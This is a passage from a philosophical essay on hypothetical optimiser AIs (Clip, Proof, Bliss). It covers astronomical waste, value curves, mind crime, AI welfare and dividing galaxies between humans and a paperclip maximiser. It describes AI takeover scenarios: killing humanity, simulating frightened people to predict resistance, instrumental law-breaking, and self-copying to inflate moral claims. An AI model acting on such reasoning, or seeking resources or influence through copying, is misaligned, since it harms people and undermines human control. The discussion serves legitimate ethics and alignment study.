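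Value may also be less fragile than the essay's title suggests. Yudkowsky accepts that some losses would leave most of it intact. His *In Praise of Boredom* ranks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human values whose loss would do the most damage, and he thinks we might want to befriend aliens who had evolved just a few such values. He adds that a sensible dislike of repetition doesn't extend to breathing. If some repetition is harmless, a critic of hedonium has to explain why repeated pleasure is more like rereading one page forever than like breathing.

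In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried that an economy could keep producing technological marvels after everyone who could feel anything was gone. He compared this to a Disneyland with no children.

An AI that follows hedonism to the letter could fill the universe with machines that feel nothing. At the Landauer limit, digital minds would produce about 10,000 times as much pleasure as living brains from the same sunlight, if they feel anything. An optimiser that maximises expected pleasure will therefore choose digital minds if it estimates the chance that they feel at more than one in 10,000. If its estimate were one in a thousand, it would accept a 99.9% risk of producing no pleasure at all. A cautious hedonist could avoid this by using some of the stars for living tissue, but an optimiser that considers only the expected total has no reason to do so.

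### What else the stars could have been used for

A paperclip does no harm by sitting there. Apart from the killing, the main thing wrong with Clip's world is that its matter and energy could have supported people. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many, using only the Virgo Supercluster, our own small part of the reachable universe:

1. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
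2. Advanced computers around a star could perform about 10^42 operations a second.
3. Simulating a person takes about 10^17 operations a second, and simulating their surroundings adds little.

So the supercluster could support 10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 people at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling it loses 10^38 lives. That is about 3 × 10^28 lives a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

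This estimate allows 10^25 people per star, about the number of living brains that the Sun could power. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, Bostrom also made an estimate with ten billion biological humans around each star, and still got more than 10^13 lives a second. He mentions Milan Ćirković's much higher estimate of at least 10^46 lives a century, but it assumes that people could use all the entropy now going to waste.

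Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of losing everything matters more than expanding quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry for effective altruists, notes that writers now typically use the phrase for expansion that fails or goes wrong, and no longer for delay. Clip's expansion goes wrong in this sense because it reaches the stars on time but puts all of them to a worthless use.

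Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living, that each counts fully however many others there are, and that later lives count as much as earlier ones. His argument works equally well under hedonism and under views that include relationships, character and the appreciation of beauty in wellbeing. It also holds if one component, such as diversity, levels off as the population grows, as long as some other significant component keeps adding up.

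The most important assumption is that creating a happy person counts as a benefit. Many people deny this. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Someone who is never created isn't deprived of anything, so on this view the loss of 10^29 lives harms no one. A larger number would make no difference, because the additional people would have no claim to be created either. But someone who gives merely possible people even a trillionth of the weight of actual people should find the figure overwhelming, since the loss each second would then be equivalent to 10^17 actual lives.

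On the "person-affecting" view, we owe something only to people who exist or will exist. Bostrom concludes that, on this view, extinction would be bad mainly because it would shorten the lives of people now alive. They would lose perhaps 40 years each, or about 3 × 10^11 years of life across eight billion people. Bostrom puts a loss of this kind in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. The loss is the same whether Clip, Proof or Bliss kills them, and on this view the pleasure of Bliss's new minds is no reason to create them.

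He adds that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from the stars, and that even a 1% chance of this could be worth a great deal to them. A person-affecting utilitarian would therefore care about the distant future after all, but would want to reach it before those people died.

It seems wrong to create a child who will feel nothing but agony, but it is difficult to say why if possible people have no claims. A second problem for this view is that our choices change who meets whom, and so which children are born. A policy that ruins the next century may therefore harm almost nobody in it, because without the policy different people would have been born.

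### How value might grow with resources

An optimiser might use part of the universe well and fill the rest with paperclips. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the value of such outcomes using gambles. By their measure, one future is twice as good as another if a coin toss between the first future and near-term extinction is exactly as good as getting the second for certain.

The table shows three ways that value could depend on x, the share of all resources that goes to their best use. On a linear view, value equals x. For a view where value levels off, the table uses 1.001x/(x + 0.001), which rises quickly at first and reaches 1 when x is 1. The last column is for the view that a good world needs pleasure, freedom, knowledge, friendship and variety together. Its value is the product of five scores, each equal to x, or x⁵.

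| Share of resources put to the best use | Linear | Levelling off | Five goods multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 91% | 0.00000001% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Linear views lead to the same kind of gamble as Clip's plain count. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free and at peace, with the Earth's nature restored. On a linear view, this is worth far less than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best use of all 20 billion reachable galaxies and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Even a perfect civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

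Letting value level off avoids those gambles, but we have to specify which value levels off. If it is the value of the whole universe, and the universe beyond our reach is vast and inhabited, anything we do adds so little to the total that the curve is almost straight over that range, and the view becomes linear in practice. If it is only the value our civilisation adds, we must decide how to count suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider subtracting bads from goods before applying the limit. A million galaxies of misery would then cancel out a million of happiness, and adding one happy solar system could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Limiting goods and bads separately avoids this, but then using one part in 10^22 of all resources for misery, roughly one star's worth, is enough to keep an otherwise happy universe below half its possible value.

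Critics of hedonium have the multiplied view in mind, on which a world's value is the product of its scores for different goods. Bliss's world scores 1 for pleasure and 0 for friendship, so its value is 0. Moorhouse and MacAskill show how demanding such views are by drawing each of five scores at random between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5, but the average product is about 0.03.

If value is this fragile, whether trying to improve it is worthwhile depends on the number of factors. With a hundred factors at 90% each, the product is under 0.003%, and perfecting one of them hardly helps. With five, the product is 59%, and perfecting one raises it to 66%. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one as barren, because our own world with all the pain removed might be worth no more than that.

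The shapes matter most when people disagree. Suppose a total hedonist has to share the universe with someone who values only ordinary human societies and thinks their value levels off as in the table. If 1% of the resources go to human societies and 99% to hedonium, the hedonist gets 99% of what they wanted and the other person gets 91%. If both had linear views, every star one gained would be a star the other lost. Bliss also has a linear view, so it wouldn't voluntarily offer even the 1%.

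The same division could appeal to one person who is unsure which theory is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn against averaging the theories by giving the best possible future the same score on each. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, anyone who learned this would have had to give linear theories less than a billionth of their former influence over choices whose effects hadn't changed. This seems absurd, but other methods have problems too, and Moorhouse and MacAskill don't settle on one.

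### Harm done on the way

None of those three curves goes below zero, but the value of a real outcome can. The most obvious harm is to the people the optimiser displaces. If eight billion people lose 40 years each, they lose about 10^19 seconds of life. Using the Sun's output, Bliss could produce that many seconds of the most intense human pleasure in half a microsecond. A total hedonist therefore has to accept that the loss from killing everyone would be negligible compared with the pleasure gained.

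For most people this is a strong reason to reject total hedonism, at least as a guide to action. A less drastic response separates how good an outcome is from whether anyone may bring it about. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note, a moral view can rank every outcome without always recommending the best one. Someone could think hedonium is better than human civilisation and still think it is wrong to murder people to make it.

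An optimiser might also create minds as tools. Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for cases such as an AI simulating people in enough detail for them to be conscious, studying how they behave under stress, and then deleting them. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, discusses *suffering subroutines*, parts of a larger computation that might suffer while doing some other job. For instance, a program that learns from penalties might find them unpleasant.

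In Bliss's world, pleasure might outweigh such harms. In Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill gives a rough personal estimate that bads like suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as goods like happiness. If a joule can produce pleasure or suffering of equal intensity, Bliss's world would become worse than nothing once the share of its resources going into suffering passed a threshold between 9% and 20%, depending on the weight. A negative utilitarian would judge it worse than nothing if it contained any suffering at all.

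Clip and Proof produce nothing of value that could offset suffering. Suppose Clip uses a billionth of the Sun's output for one year to simulate frightened people, so that it can learn how real ones might resist. If each simulation feels, and uses as much energy as a living brain, that would be 2 × 10^16 years of distress. Everyone who has ever lived has had perhaps 4 × 10^12 years of life in total, so Clip would have caused thousands of times as much distress as human history would contain if every one of those years had been spent in distress. Clip's world would then be worse than an empty one, however many paperclips it made.

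Checking simple lines of proof probably involves no suffering, but Proof needs machines to run its power supply. A full swarm could have 4 × 10^16 collectors, each with its own control program. Even if the chance that these programs suffer is only one in a million, the expected number of sufferers is 40 billion, five times the present human population, for as long as the swarm lasts.

These harms are far from certain. A simulation good enough to predict people might not be conscious, and an efficient optimiser would use the crudest model that worked. A control program might have no feelings, or mostly pleasant ones. Conversion would also end a great deal of existing suffering, including that of the tens of billions of animals in factory farms. A negative utilitarian would have to prefer a painlessly completed Clip world, with no minds in it, to almost any world with people. But Clip and Proof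 would accept any amount of suffering to gain a single point, so nothing in their objectives would limit suffering that turned out to be useful. Some of the minds they created might be happy, but people simulated to predict how they would resist extermination probably would not be.

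## Whether an AI's own objective has moral weight

So far we have judged each converted universe by how good it would be for people, animals and the minds an optimiser creates, but not for the optimiser itself. Clip pursues paperclips more single-mindedly than any person has ever pursued anything. We now consider whether that gives anyone a reason to let it make some.

The answer depends on whether anyone can wrong Clip, whether getting paperclips is good for Clip, and how much that good counts against what everyone else wants. If people promise Clip a tonne of steel for running a power station and then don't deliver, they may have wronged it even if the steel would have done it no good. Wanting paperclips doesn't guarantee that getting them is good for Clip, since a person who doesn't know they're allergic to cherries can want cherry pie, get it, and be worse off. And even if getting paperclips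 is good for Clip, its interests may count for very little, as many people believe the interests of shrimp do.

The orthogonality thesis holds that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. It concerns only which minds are possible, so it doesn't settle whether Clip's goal has moral weight. A brilliant paperclip maker could exist whether or not it would feel anything, and whether or not its wishes matter. Some people infer from the thesis that Clip's goal is as respectable as ours, and others that it is arbitrary and nobody need respect it, but neither conclusion follows.

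### Does Clip want paperclips in the sense that matters?

According to hedonists, if Clip feels nothing, then nothing is good or bad for it, and it has no claim to steel. If it does feel, paperclips are good for it only to the extent that they give it pleasure.

On desire theories, Clip may have a claim without feeling anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for this in *AI Wellbeing* using much simpler systems called *language agents*, programs that give a language model a memory and a way to make plans. In a 2023 experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. Each began with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. It recorded what it observed in a file, which the language model used to plan the next day. One agent's goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party. It went round the town inviting everyone, asked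 what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in its plans.

The party-planning agent meets several philosophical tests for wanting a party. On one popular theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true, and the agent was so disposed. On another, a being has whatever desires make the best sense of its behaviour, and the agent's behaviour that day is hard to explain unless it wanted the party. Some philosophers also require an inner representation of the thing wanted that drives what the being does. The agent's representation was an English sentence in a file. Clip passes all these tests more easily than the party planner, since everything it does serves the paperclip count.

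*Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) argues that the leading versions of hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory don't imply that any present AI has wellbeing. Other critics doubt that a sentence in a file functions as a desire. These doubts matter less for Clip, which is imaginary, so we can give it whatever structure a desire needs. A harder objection is that this kind of wanting may not be what makes a life go well.

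The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees switched off. Turning them on doesn't seem to do him any good. Chris Heathwood therefore distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only attraction counts towards welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an AI might be genuinely attracted to an action when it reasons its way there from its basic goals, and not when it acts from habit or malfunction. Clip would meet this test, but so would a man in Quinn's state who spent a week planning how to get into a locked house to turn on a radio, and his success still seems to do nothing for him. The test doesn't address whether achieving such a goal benefits the being that has it, because it covers only how the being gets from its goals to its actions.

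Another problem for desire theories is that people want things that have nothing to do with their own lives. In Derek Parfit's example, you meet a sick stranger on a train, hope she recovers, and never hear of her again. If she recovers, you have what you wanted, but it's hard to see how your life has improved. Clip would be in a similar position with most of its paperclips, because after about 150 billion years the galaxy groups it had converted could no longer signal one another, and no part of Clip could find out whether the clips elsewhere still existed. A desire theory that doesn't count the stranger's recovery as a benefit to you would probably exclude nearly all the paperclips as benefits to Clip.

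### Desires without feelings

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use a principle they call Simple Connection to answer the objection that Clip may have desires but only conscious beings have welfare. Under this principle, a being can have welfare if and only if it can have at least one of the things that make lives go well. If satisfied desires are one of those things, and a being can have desires without being conscious, then a being can have welfare without being conscious.

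We could avoid this conclusion by holding that a being must be conscious for anything to be good for it. Against this, they imagine a being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. On this view, satisfying its desires does it no good. Now suppose it has a single experience, an unchanging white field of vision. It meets the requirement, but it's hard to believe that satisfying the same desires now makes its life go well. Adding constant mild pleasure, unconnected to anything it does, wouldn't make this easier to believe.

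They also point out that a desire can come true while you are in a dreamless sleep, and that you might say on waking that your life had improved overnight. We could answer that welfare requires only the *capacity* for consciousness. But then a being that had this capacity and never used it would meet the requirement, which removes much of the reason for caring about consciousness.

The white field example is a good argument against requiring consciousness of just any kind for welfare, but not against the view that wanting must itself involve feeling. Experiencing a white field makes no difference to welfare because it has nothing to do with what the being wants, whereas delight at success and dismay at failure plausibly would make a difference. Some desire theorists now hold that wanting must involve feeling, which means that an unfeeling Clip has no claim even if welfare consists in getting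 what you want. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, a 2026 reply to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, also holds that AI welfare requires consciousness, specifically sentience.

Philosophers sometimes imagine "Vulcans", who see and think consciously but never feel pleasure or displeasure. A Vulcan might judge a piece of mathematics to be worth forty years of work. Most of us would think it wrong to burn her notes, but it's difficult to say why if, as this position implies, nothing can be good or bad for her. Her case may do little to show that Clip's objective has moral weight, though, because she judges that her work is worth doing, while Clip need only rank outcomes by counting.

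Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think we may never know whether any AI has wellbeing, and they recommend extreme caution. With Clip, that means trying not to mistreat it while also not letting it threaten us. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that doing both will be extremely challenging if we create AIs that merit moral consideration. The obvious ways to make Clip safe are to confine it, rewrite its objective or switch it off, and these are also likely ways to wrong it, if it can be wronged.

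### Could Clip be a worthy successor?

Paul Christiano asked in 2018 which unaligned AIs we should be glad to hand the future to. In a deliberately implausible example, he imagined simulating evolution until it produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then giving that civilisation control of the real world. Nobody would have designed these beings to share our values. But we could first check whether they would do the same for others in our position, and Christiano finds the golden rule very compelling. Clip would fail this check because it would never give up anything it could turn into paperclips. One reader replied that we would still be using our own values to judge who is worthy, since many people would welcome a strange and wonderful civilisation but few would want a boring one.

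Christiano also warned against thinking of AIs as our children. He wrote that it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations, and to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

Matthew Barnett is more sympathetic in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, arguing that a civilisation of paperclip makers could be conscious and take satisfaction in its work. A person's wish for a luxury watch seems no worthier in itself than an AI's wish for a paperclip, but satisfying either might benefit someone who matters morally. He also thinks real AIs will probably want less peculiar things than paperclips, because they learn largely from human writing. He finds it highly plausible that unaligned AIs will have as much right as we do to exist and satisfy their preferences.

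Even if he is right about that, a conscious Clip could still waste almost everything, because it makes paperclips and any happy minds would be a by-product. Suppose a billionth of its energy goes to control systems that enjoy their work as much as a person at their happiest, and that these use as much energy as living brains. If Clip used every star its fastest probes could reach, this would produce about 4 × 10^54 seconds of pleasure. All the people who have ever lived have had only about 10^20 seconds of life between them, but Bliss would produce as much pleasure as Clip from just 20 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Christiano argues more generally that if you wouldn't be glad for an AI to achieve its goal, you probably won't get much value from side effects, because nobody is optimising for them.

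Barnett answers that people might do no better. Few are total utilitarians, and most want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families. So in a future that people control, minds might also exist mainly because they are useful for production. But some people care about filling the universe with good lives. If they got just 1% of the galaxies and created minds there as happy and efficient as Clip's control systems, those minds would produce ten million times as much pleasure as the by-products above. This gives total utilitarians a strong reason to prefer human control, provided such people would get their 1%.

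None of this gives Clip permission to kill anyone, and Barnett doesn't suggest that it does. He thinks human extinction from AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die, and he counts this as a good reason to work on alignment.

### Neighbours who like paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Joe Carlsmith asks how we should treat agents who want different things than we do. He notes that utilitarianism has an embarrassing amount in common with Clip. Human bodies are neither hedonium nor paperclips, so a utilitarian or Clip, given enough power, would have a reason to use our atoms for something else. He thinks a nice agent gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. For example, if you woke up among aliens and could safely kill them all, their wish to live would be a reason not to.

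Carlsmith imagines a sect of people who love paperclips. They are kind, keep the law, and spend their own money filling their garages with boxes of them. A liberal society has no more reason to interfere with this than with stamp collecting. The sect then grows rich through honest trade until it controls most of the future's resources. Everyone else keeps secure and ample space for their own projects, but most of the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste of potential. He also thinks it differs greatly from murder and theft, and compares it to one country beating another to a piece of empty land. By this comparison, others may compete with the sect for the galaxies but may not treat its members as invaders.

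Clip, as we defined it, differs from this sect because it obeys the law only while that produces more paperclips, so people may defend themselves against it as they would against any aggressor. The argument for restraint applies once Clip is safely contained, or if it never had the power to attack. Carlsmith thinks we should help such agents, on their own terms, where this takes few resources. A million paperclips would take a tonne of steel, so we could perhaps let a contained Clip have its warehouse.

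He is open to extending this to agents that aren't sentient. Aliens might value some inner property that they have and humans lack, and we wouldn't want them to conclude that they could treat us however they liked. But without sentience as the test, he needs another way to tell Clip from a thermostat. He suggests, while admitting that this is hand-waving, looking at how agent-like and sophisticated a system is and whether it would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances.

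It also leaves open how much help is enough. A million paperclips is a negligible part of the 2 × 10^50 that Clip could make, and if Clip's desires have moral weight, it has a reason to ask for the rest.

### Whoever makes the most copies

In 1974 Robert Nozick described *utility monsters*, beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the people making it lose. He objected that if only total welfare matters, we should all be sacrificed to the monster.

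Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers could build *super-beneficiaries*, beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would provide 120 months of life instead of one. Such minds could also feel more intense pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever reproducing again, while no single meal affects its reproduction as much. Engineers would not need to copy this imbalance when designing digital minds.

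Clip would make a poor super-beneficiary because its desire for more paperclips can never be fully satisfied. Another of Shulman and Bostrom's examples is a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, and so already has what it wants. Someone trying to satisfy as many desires as possible would switch Clip off and use its computers to run minds like that.

Clip's main advantage is that it can copy itself. If a copy needs as much computing as our middle estimate for a brain, it would use about 450 watts on a B200 chip. The world's data centres could run about 120 million copies at their average power in 2025. After seven doublings of that power, the copies would outnumber living people by nearly two to one. A full swarm could run about 10^14 copies for every person now alive.

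If a desire's moral weight depends on how many beings have it, the copies of Clip decide the outcome. A court that divided spare steel equally among all who wanted some would give one Clip among eight billion people almost nothing. It would give eight billion Clips half the steel, and 800 billion Clips 99%. The copies wouldn't care which of them received it, because they all want the same paperclips to exist.

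Others can play the same game. Suppose Clip and a staple maker spend x and y on copies, and the court splits a prize R between them in proportion to the copies. Clip's net gain is

Rx/(x + y) − x

When x = y = R/4, neither rival can do better by changing its own spending, so half the prize goes to copies made only to claim it. With n equally matched rivals, the fraction lost is (n − 1)/n, or 99% for a hundred rivals.

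Weighting desires by strength is also unreliable. Clip scores one point per paperclip. If it rewrote its objective to score a trillion points per paperclip, it would make the same choices, but a court that added up raw scores would have to give its desires a trillion times as much weight.

### Repairs and what they cost

We can correct the inflated scores simply by rescaling every agent's scores so that its worst possible outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1. This also does a lot to protect the Earth. If Clip's best outcome is 2 × 10^50 paperclips, turning all the Earth's iron into paperclips raises its rescaled score by only 10^-23.

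Shulman and Bostrom object that rescaling methods can give a digital thermostat as much say as a person, and that they ignore the emotional signs by which we judge how badly somebody wants something. They add that powerful agents may see no reason to accept a rule that gives them the same weight as the powerless. Rescaling also still gives every copy of Clip a full say, and it favours simple minds. If a mind's only wish is for someone to press a red button, one press takes it from 0 to 1, while a person with ten equally strong wishes gains only a tenth of a point from each.

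If we gave less moral weight to desires that somebody deliberately designed, we would need to explain why desires shaped by parents, schools and advertisers still count in full. The discount could also be cruel. A company could build minds that desperately want to stay switched on, then ignore that wish because the company had put it there.

A better version counts those desires but requires that they be met from their creator's share of resources. If Clip receives a fixed share and then copies itself, the copies have to live on that share, so Clip gains nothing by making more. But the copies may be poor because of a decision they had no part in. Someone also has to choose when to fix the shares, and beings who appear later with no maker to support them get nothing.

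Rights limit what we can justify by adding up interests. On this approach, nobody may kill a person to make paperclips, however many Clips would like it, because we compare the person's life with one copy's wish for more paperclips, and the life always matters more. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate a single being whose claims outweigh ours with a crowd whose claims do so collectively. One-to-one comparison protects people from a crowd with trivial claims, but not from a single being with enormous ones. It may not protect them from every crowd either. Shulman and Bostrom expect owners to delete and replace digital minds very often. If each copy stands to lose its existence when the power goes off, its claim looks much more like a person's, and numbers may matter again.

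Rights also give less guidance when nobody's life or property is at stake. *Super-beneficiaries*, an Alignment Forum entry, observes that views based on duties and rights are usually insensitive to scale and may give no weight to how anyone uses other galaxies. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if nobody violates a right, beings with stronger claims to public aid would leave less of it for everyone else.

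Bargaining might replace all these methods, with each party's weight depending on what it could achieve without a deal. Copies would then count only for the power they add. Shulman and Bostrom think this comes perilously close to "might makes right". It also offers nothing to the weak, and humans would be the weak party after a takeover.

The most workable arrangement is probably to protect lives and homes with rights and to divide everything else into fixed shares that makers can't enlarge by copying. It still needs someone strong enough to enforce it.

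### Dividing the galaxies

Such an arrangement also needs a way to set the shares. Suppose people's rescaled score is 1 − e^(−1,000x), where x is their share of all reachable resources. Their score rises quickly as x grows, then levels off. Clip's score is linear, so it equals Clip's own share, 1 − x.

Increasing people's share, x, raises their score at the rate 1,000e^(−1,000x) and lowers Clip's at the rate 1. The total is highest where these rates are equal, at x = ln(1,000)/1,000, or 0.69%. People then get 99.9% of what they want and Clip gets 99.3%. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them, as the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining when both sides get nothing without a deal, gives almost the same answer.

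| People's share of resources | People's score if it levels off | Clip's score | People's score if it is linear | People's score if it levels off but they hate paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 99.9% | 0.1% | −37% |
| 0.69% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.69% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

People's 0.69% share is still about 140 million galaxies. It could include the Earth, since Clip's score doesn't depend on where its iron comes from. The result hardly depends on how much weight Clip's score gets. Even if it had only a millionth of the weight of people's, the best split would leave people with just 2.1%, because they would have almost no use for more.

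As with the hedonist who had to share the universe, a deal like this doesn't work if both sides' values are linear in the resources they get. Adding their scores with equal weight gives the same total for every split, so it provides no basis for choosing one. If one side gets even slightly more weight, adding gives that side everything. Multiplying the scores gives each side half.

This problem can return even if most people's values level off, because some people's don't. Suppose a few hedonists with linear values also want the 99.3%, and we judge that their score deserves 1% more weight than Clip's. Maximizing the total then gives the hedonists all of it and Clip nothing. If we instead judge that Clip's score deserves 1% more, Clip gets all of it. A 1% difference in moral weight would therefore decide who gets almost every reachable galaxy, and nobody can measure moral weight nearly that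 precisely.

A similar failure occurs if people hate paperclips. In the last column of the table, they lose a point if all the resources become paperclips, and proportionally less if only some do. A 0.69% share of the resources then leaves them barely better off than if nothing existed. They gain from every galaxy they take away from Clip, even if they do nothing with it, so the value they get from resources rises almost linearly instead of levelling off. If they hate paperclips any more than that, the total is highest when Clip gets nothing.

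Many people who don't hate paperclips would still hate what Clip might do to make them, such as simulating frightened people. The deal could let Clip keep its 99.3% on the condition that it used only machines that can't suffer. Clip would lose some efficiency but still get most of its paperclips. No condition helps when the other side hates the product itself. An optimiser that scored a point for every mind in agony would pursue exactly what others most want to prevent, and Carlsmith's tolerance doesn't extend to people who want to use their own backyards as torture chambers.
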